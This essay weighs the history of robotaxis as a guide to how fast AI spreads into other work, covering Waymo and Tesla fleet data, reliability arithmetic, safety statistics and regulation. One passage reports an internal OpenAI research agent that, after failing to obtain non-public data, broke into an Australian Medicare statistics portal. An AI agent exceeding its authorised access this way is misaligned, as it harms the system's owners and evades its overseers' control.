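# Self-Driving Cars as a Reference Class for How Fast AI Is Deployed

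## The comparison and the record of driverless cars

A driverless car is a car driven by software. Engineers built working examples in the 1980s. People can now hire robotaxis, which carry passengers with no human driver in the car, in more than a dozen American cities and several Chinese ones. Robotaxis still do a tiny share of all driving. Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) often cite this history when estimating how soon AI systems will take on other kinds of work, such as programming, law or medicine.

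The argument is that driverless cars gave convincing demonstrations early, then took far longer to become a product than those demonstrations had led people to expect, and that other uses of AI, which also produce impressive demonstrations, will follow the same pattern. The claims about cars are fairly easy to check and mostly hold. People disagree about whether the pattern extends to other uses of AI.

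### What one case can tell a forecaster

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster uses to predict a new case, assuming the new one resembles them. To estimate how long a kitchen renovation will take, a homeowner can add up the time for each step in the builder's plan, or ask how long the last thirty renovations in the neighbourhood took. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky argued for the second method, because plans tend to leave out the things that go wrong.

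Thirty past renovations give a forecaster an average and a spread, which shows how far off the average might be. With only one, the forecaster cannot tell whether it was typical. Driverless cars are a single case, and people choose it because it was slow and famous, which is a poor way to draw a sample. A forecaster who had picked spam filters would have formed a different impression. The case is also unfinished, so we know only that driverless cars take longer to spread than the time that has passed so far. And a single case cannot show whether the delay was caused by the difficulty of the task, the law, the hardware or the consequences of a crash.

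One case can still refute a rule. Driverless cars are a counterexample to the rule that a good demonstration means a product within a couple of years, but they do not show how common such counterexamples are.

The comparison's relevance also depends on which delay the forecaster has in mind. Invention is when someone first makes a technology work, adoption is when a particular person or firm decides to start using it, and diffusion is its spread through an economy, which can take decades after the first adopters start using it. Slow diffusion of robotaxis is therefore weak evidence against a forecast that AI will soon be *able* to do some job, but much better evidence against a forecast that most employers will soon use it for that job.

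Arguments about whether self-driving "is here yet" often come from a similar confusion about grades of automation. SAE International, an engineers' standards body, rates automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the car steers and brakes but a person must watch the road the whole time, as with the driver-assistance software that Tesla sells to car owners. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within set areas and conditions. A Level 5 car would need none anywhere, and in any conditions, that a person could drive. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, operates at Level 4, and nobody operates at Level 5. People looking at the same car may therefore disagree about whether the problem is solved or nowhere near solved, because some mean Level 4 and others mean Level 5.

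### From 1986 to the first passengers

In 1986 researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a computer-filled van that could steer itself along a road. Google began its self-driving car project in 2009, well before current machine learning methods took over the field, as Axios notes in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. The early cars already drove well. Andrej Karpathy, who later led Tesla's self-driving software, remembers a faultless ride around Palo Alto in about 2014. He now cites that ride as a reason to distrust demonstrations.

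Google's project became a separate company, Waymo, in 2016. For years its cars carried safety drivers, employees at the wheel ready to take over. By Waymo's own count, which Kothari cites in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, its cars took ten years to drive their first 10 million miles on public roads and one year to drive the next 10 million. In 2020 Waymo began removing the safety drivers and opened fully driverless rides to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. This was about six years after Karpathy's perfect drive, and the service covered only a small part of one sunny metropolitan area.

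In October 2019, according to Carscoops, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told investors to expect over a million Tesla robotaxis in service within twelve months. Tesla's service opened in June 2025 in Austin, Texas. Fortune (2025) reported that it had 10 or 12 cars, confined to a limited area, with a person in the passenger seat in case of trouble. By then Musk was promising hundreds of thousands of vehicles, if not a million, for the following year. These forecasts are better evidence about Musk than about the technology, since a company that sells cars and shares has its own reasons for optimism.

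Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got further than Tesla and then stopped. On October 2, 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24 and accused the company of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise halted its driverless cars across the country two days later. On December 10, 2024, General Motors announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, citing the time and money needed to expand it and growing competition. Any account of why the field moved slowly should include both the crash, which started Cruise's decline, and these commercial reasons.

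### Waymo in late 2026

Waymo opened its service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, and *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) put its total at 14 cities. The number of cities with driverless service is a popular yardstick, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano has placed bets on it. Access in a new city usually starts with a waiting list. On October 14, Waymo announced that anyone in San Antonio, San Diego or Tampa could now hail a car (*From the road*, 2026). Two weeks later, it added nearly 250 square miles of coverage in five areas in one week (Lambert, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, 2026).

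Waymo does not publish the size of its fleet in each city, so the available figures are estimates. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a Bloomberg breakdown from September: more than 1,200 cars in the San Francisco area, more than 900 in Los Angeles, more than 500 in Phoenix, and smaller numbers elsewhere, down to a few dozen each in San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa. The entries add up to about 3,600 cars, plus the few dozen in each of those last four cities.

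Fortune (2026) reported that Waymo gave more than 400,000 rides a week nationwide in February, when it served six metropolitan areas. The most detailed data come from California, where the Public Utilities Commission requires operators to file reports. Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides there in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That was a record, and 50% more than in September 2025.

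The record followed a summer decline. Californians took about 288,000 rides a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, and rides for the whole third quarter were 3% below the second. Waymo had taken its cars off freeways for more than two months and began to put them back only at the end of July. Hubbard thinks this pause lines up with the dip, though the data cannot prove that it was the cause. Waymo had already launched freeway driving, so its service shrank for a couple of months, which a chart of cities opened would not show. Waymo has also had to issue a recall over construction zones.

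Miles driven are a worse measure of the spread of robotaxis than rides, because they include miles with no rider aboard. Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, up 18% from the second, while rides fell. Most of the extra driving was empty. Cars had no rider for 47.9% of all miles, up from 41.1% the quarter before. Any taxi drives empty on its way to a pickup, but an increase of that size needs some other explanation. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, that Waymo may have been using cars to prepare for new territory, or that the fleet may have been poorly distributed while the freeways were only partly open.

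Company staff give a driverless car remote assistance when its software is uncertain how to proceed. The car stops and sends a query, and a person might tell it which lane to take or draw a path around an obstacle. Hubbard found 161,824 such stops in California in the third quarter, about 4 per 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles. The rate per mile was the same in the previous quarter.

The cars still need human help, but far less than one person per vehicle. The stops come to about 1,760 a day across a California fleet of more than 2,000 cars. The filings do not give their length, but if each took five minutes of staff time, which is a generous assumption, the total would be just under 150 hours of work a day, or about four minutes per car. Staff also have to wait for calls, so the true wage bill is higher. At the present rate, a fleet ten times as large would need help ten times as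 often.

### How many Teslas drive with nobody in them

Tesla's driverless fleet has grown so quickly that most published comparisons are out of date. In May 2026, when Texas first required operators to register their driverless vehicles, Tesla listed 42 and Waymo 577, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026). Carscoops put the number of Teslas running without an employee aboard at 20 nationwide. By November 17, the Texas register held 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *单日新增200辆，Cybercab在特斯拉得州Robotaxi车队占比超一半* (2026). Of the Teslas, 773 were Cybercabs, two-seaters with no steering wheel or pedals, and 734 were Model Ys. By the end of the month, Tesla had 1,107 Cybercabs registered in Texas, as Hale reported in *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026).

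A registered car may be sitting in a parking lot. Hale adds that riders had logged only 518 of those 1,107 Cybercabs. The same caution applies to Waymo, whose 1,321 Texas registrations are more than double Bloomberg's September estimate of about 500 cars in the state.

Counts based on sightings err in the other direction and come out too low. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's active robotaxi fleet in Austin crashes back to 8 vehicles*, used crowd-sourced data to report that only eight Teslas had carried riders in Austin in the week before September 22. That can't be right. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile on September 3, according to Dow (2026), in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. By the end of September the total was close to 2 million miles (3.2 million kilometres), according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, on the Chinese news site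 Tencent. The total had therefore grown by about 250,000 miles a week. If eight cars in Austin had driven even half of those miles, each would have covered more than 15,000 miles a week, but a car driven nonstop at 60 miles an hour would cover only about 10,000.

Mileage gives a better estimate of how many driverless cars Tesla was running. Tesla's cars drove 558,000 driverless miles in its best week up to mid-October, while Waymo's averaged 3.90 million a week in the spring (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Based on Waymo's September fleet size, that is roughly 1,100 miles per car per week. If Tesla's cars averaged the same distance, about 500 of them were running without a supervisor inside, or somewhat fewer if Waymo's fleet was smaller in spring than in September.

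The number of cars has probably grown since. IT之家 reported that from November 11 the Model Ys in Dallas ran around the clock without a safety monitor. On December 2 Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles, though Kothari could not establish whether that included supervised driving. If all of those miles were unsupervised, the weekly total must have kept growing by about 15% a week through October and November, which is fast but consistent with the double-digit weekly growth Tesla reported in October. The evidence supports only a rough estimate of several hundred cars in mid-October and perhaps a thousand by early December, which is about a thousandth of Musk's million.

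Companies outside the United States also offer driverless rides. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, reported 3.1 million fully driverless rides for its Apollo Go service in the third quarter of 2025.

### Slow or fast

Driverless cars have taken forty years to get this far, counting from the van in Pittsburgh. They began carrying the public without a safety driver eleven years after Google's project started, and reached 14 American cities after seventeen. Waymo's cars were covering about 200 million miles a year at their spring 2026 rate. Americans drive a little over three trillion miles a year, according to the Federal Highway Administration, so Waymo accounted for about one mile in 16,000.

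Deployment looks faster when measured from 2020. Waymo's cars have driven 271.3 million miles without a safety driver since then, and Lambert reports that 50.7 million of those, nearly a fifth of the company's driverless total, came in the second quarter of 2026. Tesla's registered fleet in Texas grew from 42 cars to more than 1,500 in under six months.

Growth from a tiny base can be fast and still take a long time to matter. If Waymo's mileage doubled every year, it would reach a tenth of American driving in a little under eleven years. At 50% a year, it would take about eighteen. California's figures support either rate, since miles there nearly doubled over the year to the third quarter and September's rides grew by half, but neither rate is certain to last. A forecaster who uses driverless cars to estimate how long deployment takes has to choose where to start and stop counting. TheTIME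 is six years if counted from the 2014 ride to the first public service without a safety driver, but more than fifty if counted from 1986 to a tenth of all American driving, assuming the faster growth rate.

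## The case that other AI will spread as slowly

The history of self-driving cars helps a forecaster only if the causes that slowed them also slow AI in other work. Some causes are clearly specific to cars, such as the price of building them. People who expect other AI to spread slowly point instead to rare failures. Engineers need years to remove these failures, and may then need even longer to convince everyone else that they are gone.

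### The march of nines

In the October 2025 podcast interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Dwarkesh Patel asked Karpathy why self-driving had taken so long. In a 2024 essay, two years after leaving Tesla, Karpathy had used self-driving as a case study for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can. He told Patel that the work was a "march of nines". Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, as from 90% success to 99%, and in his experience takes as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. He thought the team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

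Extra nines of reliability matter because small failure rates compound over long jobs. If a job has 100 steps that must all go right, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step raised to the 100th power.

| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of job finished half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 in 38,000 | about 7 steps |
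| 99% | 37% | about 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | about 690 steps |
| 99.99% | 99% | about 6,900 steps |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time looks very reliable to anyone who watches it do one step, but it fails at a 100-step job nearly two times in three.

The last column is more encouraging. Each nine makes the manageable job ten times longer, so if every nine takes the same work, steady effort makes that length grow exponentially. Whether progress is slow depends on how long a nine takes and how many the job needs. Tesla took roughly two years per nine. Human drivers kill about one person per 100 million miles, which is nearly eight nines per mile, and a team that started from 90% would need twelve to eighteen years to match that at Tesla's pace. This estimate is rough because Karpathy did not say whether he was counting per mile, per trip or per manoeuvre. A job that needs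 three nines would take the same team three to five years. The argument doesn't establish the pace for other kinds of AI, but METR, a group that tests AI systems, has measured it directly.

The table also assumes that one bad step ruins the job. If a system makes as many mistakes as before but catches and repairs nine in ten of them, its reliability per step has in effect risen from, say, 99% to 99.9%.

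Karpathy said that self-driving cars took so long partly because their failures can do so much harm, and that failures in production software can too. A careless change can leak the Social Security numbers of hundreds of millions of people, and he thought the possible damage in software was almost unbounded. He exempted "vibe coding", in which a person describes a program and accepts more or less whatever the AI writes. Patel estimated that a human driver makes a mistake about once in seven years. He added that a coding agent (an AI that programs by itself) would write seven years' worth of code in far less time, so at the same error rate it would make mistakes much more often.

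This argument works for banking systems and hospital records, but not for a good deal of other software. A coding agent can also be less reliable than a self-driving car and still match the people it would replace, because human drivers are extremely reliable per mile, while human programmers often ship security holes.

Karpathy conceded part of this, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical and that he expected software to spread faster as a result. He still expected agents to take about a decade to work as well as an employee, which he called an intuition drawn from about fifteen years of watching AI forecasts. In October 2025 he complained that agents "just don't work" because they could not remember what people told them and used computers badly. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so that complaint is now much more outdated than the arithmetic.

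### Learning where mistakes are costly

Karpathy's rule does not explain why a nine should take years, but *AI as Normal Technology* offers a reason. The essay, by Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, was published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Driverless cars improve in a loop in which a better car can drive in more realistic conditions, the driving yields better data, and engineers use the data to build a better car. But nobody will put a mediocre car on the roads of a whole city just to collect data faster, so safety limits how much bigger each round can be than the last.

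They contrast this with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It also improved in a loop, but it passed the best human players within hours, while the cars took more than two decades. AlphaZero could learn so fast because losing a game does no harm and a computer can play enormous numbers of them. For example, if the cap allowed each round of a car company's testing to be only twice as large as the one before, and each round took six months, then even the best engineers would need twenty rounds, or ten years, to expand testing a millionfold.

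Waymo's mileage fits this picture fairly well. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports that the company had driven 7.14 million miles without a human driver by the end of October 2023. By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million, a doubling about every six months. The loop was very slow for a decade and then quite fast. If other work follows the same course, most of the delay will come at the beginning, and forecasters who extrapolate from the early years will underestimate the speed of later deployment.

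Waymo's growth has not been smooth, though. It had reached 170.7 million miles by the end of December 2025, which means it drove about 50 million in each of the first two quarters of 2026, with hardly any increase from the first to the second. Its withdrawal from freeways may be part of the reason.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same limit wherever errors are harmful and nobody can simulate the work well. They call the result a capability-reliability gap, meaning the gap between what a system can do sometimes and what it does reliably. Their examples include booking travel and customer service. A botched hotel reservation does far less harm than a crash, but a company still won't let an agent ruin thousands of holidays so that it can learn. They add that much of an organisation's knowledge is in its employees' heads, and that firms may refuse to share sensitive data with AI companies. Each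 industry, and sometimes each firm, may then have to go through its own loop of deploying AI and learning from its errors.

How far this extends to other AI depends on how much a system can practise without acting in the real world. An AI can practise programming almost as freely as AlphaZero practised its games, because a computer can run a program and check the output. Medicine allows little practice of this kind. Driving allows somewhat more than it used to. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes tens of billions of simulated miles, in which the surrounding traffic reacts to what the company's car does. Narayanan and Kapoor's two decades therefore include years when engineers had much poorer simulators than they have now.

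### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Suppose a company has built a car as safe as a human driver. To show this from the car's driving record, the company needs an enormous number of miles, because people die so rarely per mile driven.

Let *r* be the number of deaths per mile with human drivers. A car with that death rate has a probability of (1 − *r*)ⁿ of driving *n* miles without a death, which is approximately e^(−*rn*) when *r* is tiny. To claim with 95% confidence that its car is no worse than human drivers, the company must drive so many miles without a death that a car with rate *r* would have at most a 5% chance of doing the same. So e^(−*rn*) must be at most 0.05, which means *rn* must be at least the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3, and the company needs about 3/*r* miles.

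*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate that 275 million test miles would be required. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which lowers the requirement to 272 million miles.

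Waymo's total of 271.3 million miles at the end of June 2026 was within a few days' driving of that mark, but it doesn't pass the test because the calculation allows no deaths. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash to involve a driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025. An empty Waymo had stopped at a red light with another car behind it when a speeding SUV driven by a human ran into them, killing one person. The Waymo was not at fault, but the national death rate counts deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one. The same calculation requires about 430 million miles with one death and about 570 million with two.

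Even then the comparison would be loose. The national rate covers country highways and motorcycles, while Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) points out. The blog Driverless Future objected that Kalra and Paddock should have counted fatal crashes rather than deaths, which would make the requirement 291 million miles. Waymo also keeps retraining its software, so its total combines the records of many slightly different versions.

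A company usually needs far more driving to show that its cars are *safer* than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a true death rate 20% below the human rate would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating the difference. Waymo would take more than fifty years to drive that far at its spring 2026 rate, or about six if it doubled its mileage every year.

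That figure depends heavily on the 20%. It also comes from a bell-curve approximation, which *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises as inaccurate when crashes are few. For a fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, the RAND formula gives 177 million miles, which can't be right because even a fleet with no deaths would need 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million. If Waymo's cars are that much safer, the company could reach that total around the end of 2027.

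Injury data can settle the question sooner than data on deaths because injuries are about seventy times as common. In Kalra and Paddock's calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that self-driving cars match human drivers, and 161 million miles would probably be enough to detect a 20% improvement. An independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, gives 81% fewer injury crashes per mile over about 50 million driverless miles. Waymo now reports an 82% reduction over its 271.3 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or a death over the same distance, and Waymo had about 3. Waymo does not report deaths separately in that comparison, and there would be too few to prove much.

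The evidence quickly gets weaker as the outcome becomes rarer. Waymo (2026) reported a statistically significant fall in injury crashes in Atlanta after 5.4 million miles. Over the same distance, a typical human driver would average only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and would have none about 30% of the time.

The time needed to prove that driverless cars are safe cannot explain why they took until 2020 to reach the public. Regulators let Waymo open its service in Phoenix with a tiny fraction of the 275 million driverless miles that proof would require. In a sense, Waymo had to launch first, since only a company that is already operating can collect that many miles. The slowness of proof matters more after launch, when insurers and city governments have to decide how far to trust a system before anyone has had time to count its worst failures.

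The formula also applies to other work. To show that an AI makes a serious mistake in no more than one contract in a thousand, a law firm needs about 3,000 contracts in a row without a serious mistake. For one in a million, it needs about 3 million. Each additional nine of reliability therefore takes ten times as much evidence to prove as the one before, even if it takes no more work to build.

An AI could draft 3,000 contracts in an afternoon, but lawyers would have to check them. Tests of an AI's accuracy can also be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a tool that the medical software company Epic made to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its predictions in testing were partly based on doctors' diagnoses.

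### How often a person has to step in

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who has worked in AI for fifty years, prefers to measure the rate of human intervention, which requires far fewer miles. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) argues that this rate will decide whether robotaxis succeed, because it will decide whether they make money. A robotaxi company saves a driver's wages but spends some of the saving on remote staff, and on gig workers who earn around $20 for jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open.

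An average rate of requests for human help can hide the peaks, and a company has to staff for its worst hour. On December 20, 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from staff. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars blocked intersections, and Waymo suspended the service. An employer with a thousand copies of the same AI agent would face a similar backlog if they all met the same unfamiliar problem on the same day.

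Brooks has published forecasts about driverless cars since January 1, 2018, and he scores them every year. His forecasts have been much more accurate than the car industry's. Of twenty predictions by executives that he collected in 2017, eighteen had come due by January 2026, and by his count none had come true. He also predicted that robotaxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. That forecast looks safe, since Waymo would have to more than triple its 14 cities in 2027.

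He has also been too pessimistic. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not pick people up and drop them off wherever they like, even in part of a major city, until 2032 at the earliest. He now admits that Waymo's San Francisco service "looks and feels like this", eight years before that date. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel. Within eleven months Tesla's Cybercabs were carrying riders in Texas.

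Brooks does not count the San Francisco service as a failed prediction, because people help the cars remotely and he calls a car "driverless" only if it needs no such help. This definition is too strict. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Level 4 standard, which requires the system to cope even when something goes wrong, without expecting a user to intervene. A staff member who suggests a lane is not driving the car, just as a dispatcher is not driving a taxi. Brooks also wrote that people believed the cars called for help every few miles, whereas California's filings show about one stop in 200. His measure of how often the cars need help is more useful than his definition, because it can show gradual improvement.

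In an earlier post, Brooks called driving a very low bound on AGI. He argued that a machine that can do everything a person can must be able to drive, so if driverless cars are late, AGI will be later. That follows from the definition, but it applies only to a machine that can do everything. AI does not acquire skills in order of how easy people find them. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam when few cities had robotaxis. The delay in driving is therefore weak evidence about any single office job.

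### Waymo on shortcuts

Better AI might let newcomers skip most of this. Several of Waymo's rivals are betting that it will, using a single "end-to-end" model that turns camera images into steering commands. In August 2026 Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that there was no such shortcut. He said Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and they did not meet its safety bar at its scale of operation.

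Waymo uses the new models. Its engineers have replaced many small programs with a few large ones, and a model trained with Google's Gemini helps the car interpret a police officer's hand signals. But Waymo considers such models too slow to control a car in real time, and it runs a separate safety system that checks every path the main software proposes. It also says that simulation and supervised driving, even billions of miles of them, cannot replace miles with nobody at the wheel, because simulators simplify odd situations and human supervisors resolve them without anyone noticing. If that is right, a company with a much better model still has to go through the slow process of testing it in cars with nobody at the wheel.

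Waymo has an interest in saying so. It has far more driverless miles than any American competitor, and Axios noted that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour its head start. In its post, Waymo also calls the attempt to upgrade driver-assistance software to full autonomy a "false summit", which Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets as a rebuke to Tesla.

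Tesla is the best available test of the claim. It relies on cameras and an end-to-end model, and its driverless fleet has grown fast. If its cars crash about as rarely as Waymo's, there was a shortcut. Nobody outside Tesla can check this yet. As of December 2025, only Waymo had published the mileage and crash data needed for the comparison, according to Scanlon and colleagues, who work for Waymo.

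## The case that driving is a special case

Critics of the comparison mostly accept that driverless cars took a long time, but argue that driving is an unusual job, so its history is a poor guide to programming or office work. They point to the kind of mistake a driver can make, the laws that govern cars, the hardware, and the way the product reaches its users.

### Work that can wait for a check

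Paul Christiano argued in 2023 that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, and the most important part of the job is avoiding mistakes in the rare hard ones. A car going 30 miles an hour covers 44 feet every second, so the driver has to be right the first time. A software engineer can test a program, fix a bug and have a colleague review the fix before anyone uses the program. Christiano therefore saw little reason to expect reliability to hold back software engineering as much as it held back driving.

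Checking an AI's work can add nines of reliability with little effort. Suppose an AI gets one software change in ten wrong, and automatic tests and a human reviewer each catch nine faults in ten. If the two checks miss faults independently, only one change in a thousand reaches users with a fault, which is three nines of reliability from an AI that has only one on its own. The real gain is smaller, because a case too odd for the tests is often too odd for the reviewer.

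All this assumes that someone checks the work before it takes effect, but AI agents increasingly act on live systems. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the breach happened on June 19, that OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12 after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, and that the team emailed the agency responsible for the portal on September 10. Nobody at the agency saw the email until the following afternoon.

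Software mistakes are easier to catch beforehand than driving mistakes, but they can be much harder to notice afterwards. People notice a car crash at once, whereas this breach may have gone unnoticed for nearly eight weeks, and its victim did not hear of it for twelve.

The incident is only weak evidence about commercial products, since the agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI found no sign that it had reached patient records. A company can also make an agent ask permission before it changes anything, whereas a car can't stop to ask in the middle of a left turn. But an agent that has to ask can work only as fast as a person answers. Christiano's distinction therefore holds well for an AI that hands over a draft, but much less well for one that acts unsupervised, which is the kind that the boldest forecasts assume.

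### Did the law keep the cars off the road?

Some people think Waymo essentially solved driving sometime between 2021 and 2024, and that regulation and the fear of lawsuits have held the cars back since. If so, the history of self-driving mainly shows how law can slow deployment. American states have regulated driverless cars very differently, so comparing them gives a rough test of this view.

California requires robotaxi companies to get permits from two state agencies. Arizona has been permissive for years, and so was Texas until 2026. If state permits were the main obstacle, robotaxis should be much more common in Arizona and Texas than in California. Herger reproduces September fleet estimates that work out to roughly 65 Waymo cars per million residents in Arizona, 55 in California and 15 in Texas. Arizona's lead fits the theory, though Arizona also had the first public service. But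 Texas is far behind California, the strictest of the three. Even the higher November count on the Texas register works out to only about 42 per million.

Other companies' progress in Texas also suggests that permits were not the main problem. In late 2025, before Texas required any special authorization, the City of Austin listed six driverless car operators. Only Waymo and Tesla had deployed their cars. Three others, including Amazon's Zoox, were testing, and Hyundai's Motional was still mapping the streets.

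Texas then became stricter. Since May 28, 2026, commercial operators have needed state authorization. A few days later, the Texas DMV's *Texas Begins Enforcement of Commercial Automated Vehicle Requirements* (2026) announced a public complaint process. FOX 26 Houston's *Texas DMV launches authorization system for automated commercial vehicles* (2026) lists the conditions for authorization, which include a recording device and the ability to reach a safe state if the system fails. The conditions are fairly light, since companies certify their own compliance, according to the enthusiast site TeslaMagz (2026). Nearly all the growth of Tesla's Texas fleet came after the new rules.

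The comparison of states is crude. California is Waymo's home and has large, rich, dense cities, so the company may tolerate a stricter regulator there to reach a better market. Permits can also delay a particular launch. Waymo needed approval from California's utilities commission to enter San Diego. *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reported the approval in mid-August, and the San Diego service opened about two weeks later. The wait was probably short, since the service opened on the same day as those in Denver and Tampa, where the commission has no authority.

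New York is better evidence for the legal explanation. *I was wrong about self-driving* is by a sceptic who had expected neighbourhood politics to make a wide rollout impossible. The writer now thinks Waymo's slow, careful expansion earned it the right to go faster, but still saw major legislative hurdles in New York, which is not among Waymo's 14 cities. A state can evidently keep robotaxis out, but most states have not tried.

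Comparing states cannot measure the effect of federal rules, which apply everywhere. NHTSA was still revising its vehicle standards for driverless cars in May 2026, when it sent a proposed rule to the White House for review, according to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026). The comparison is also a poor way to measure the effect of lawsuits, which a company can face in any state. Liability is hard to separate from technology because a company rarely has to pay damages if its cars hurt few people, so a company's fear of lawsuits may reflect doubts about its own software.

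### A licence for software

Even if the law had been the main thing slowing the deployment of self-driving cars, other uses of AI might face legal limits too. Doctors, lawyers and accountants need licences, and an AI that does their work is subject to the same rules.

Utah has tried to loosen those rules. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. For prescriptions, the office first used this power to let a company called Doctronic automate routine renewals. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne.

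ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a pilot with three stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician must approve each prescription before it goes out. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from topical treatments that physicians have approved in advance, and it does not handle severe acne.

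This resembles Waymo's gradual removal of its safety drivers, though the numbers are far smaller. If physicians found no serious mistake in 500 cases, they could use the calculation that Kalra and Paddock applied to cars to say with 95% confidence that the true rate was below 3 in 500, or about 1 in 170. That may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be nowhere near good enough for blood thinners, which would need a pilot with many more patients.

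Nolla can collect its 500 cases without building anything, so it could finish in months, while Waymo's process took years. But Utah can waive only its own rules. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves federal questions open, including whether the app is a medical device that needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration. To prescribe nationwide, a company would have to settle those questions and then deal with every other state, much as Waymo expands city by city.

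Caution can slow software even where no licence is involved. Narayanan and Kapoor describe about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about people, for example by predicting who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most of these systems still rely on decades-old methods with a few hand-picked inputs. They attribute this largely to safety, because complex models fail in ways that testers do not anticipate. Another possible reason is that there has been little to gain by switching, since complex models often predict such outcomes little better than simple ones.

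### Cars, chips and older software

Waymo needs more cars to serve many more customers, while a software company can add a million customers without making something new for each one. DiMauro (2026) reports in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* that Waymo had about 4,000 cars in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, using some of the $5 billion it has just borrowed. The cars need sensors and computers, and Stumpf (2026) adds in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* that the company will need more remote staff.

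If Waymo meets that target and each car keeps driving about 1,100 miles a week, the fleet will cover about 1.1 billion miles a year. That is one of every 2,800 miles driven in the United States. Covering a tenth of American driving would take between five and six million cars.

Territory also grows piece by piece. The service areas in Herger's list add up to about 1,600 square miles, roughly four fifths of the land area of Delaware. Before opening a new area to the public, Waymo has to map it, find depots for charging and cleaning the cars, and test there.

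These limits mostly explain the years since 2020. Before then Waymo did not need thousands of cars, because it did not yet trust its software to carry the public without a safety driver. A shortage of vehicles therefore cannot explain the six years between Karpathy's faultless ride and the first public service. The hardware argument matters little for estimating how long AI takes to get from a good demonstration to a dependable product, but it matters much more for estimating how fast a dependable product spreads.

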